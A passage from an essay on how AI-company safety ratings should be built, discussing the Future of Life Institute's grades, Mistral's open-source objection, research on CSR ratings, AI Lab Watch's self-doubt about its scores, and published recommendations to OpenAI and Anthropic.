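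The standard matters because a ranking can make a poor company look good. The Future of Life Institute grades companies against absolute standards, but "first of nine" is still easier to remember than a C+. Any standard also assumes something about who is responsible for safety. Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's index penalises open-source efforts like its own, arguing that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need. The institute can reasonably expect more of developers, but it should say so in the standard so that readers who agree with Mistral know how to discount the grade.

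Raters should list faults separately from merits. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that firms with more environmental "concerns" from a ratings agency had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years, but that the agency's "strengths" didn't accurately predict either. If that holds for AI companies, a list of broken promises predicts a company's future conduct better than a list of its safety initiatives, and a grade that averages the two loses some of that information.

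Raters should also say how much they trust their own numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the creator of AI Lab Watch wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. A reader asked why, in that case, the site was so full of numbers. The answer was that they were much better than nothing. That is fair, but a visitor who saw only the scores would not have known about the creator's doubts.

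Raters most often leave out the last row of the table, but the pollution research suggests that it could do the most good, since a firm is more likely to respond when it can see a cheap way to improve. The Future of Life Institute does part of this by publishing recommendations. It tells OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and tells Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. It doesn't say how much either change would raise the company's grade, so Anthropic can't tell whether restoring the promise would turn its C+ into a B.
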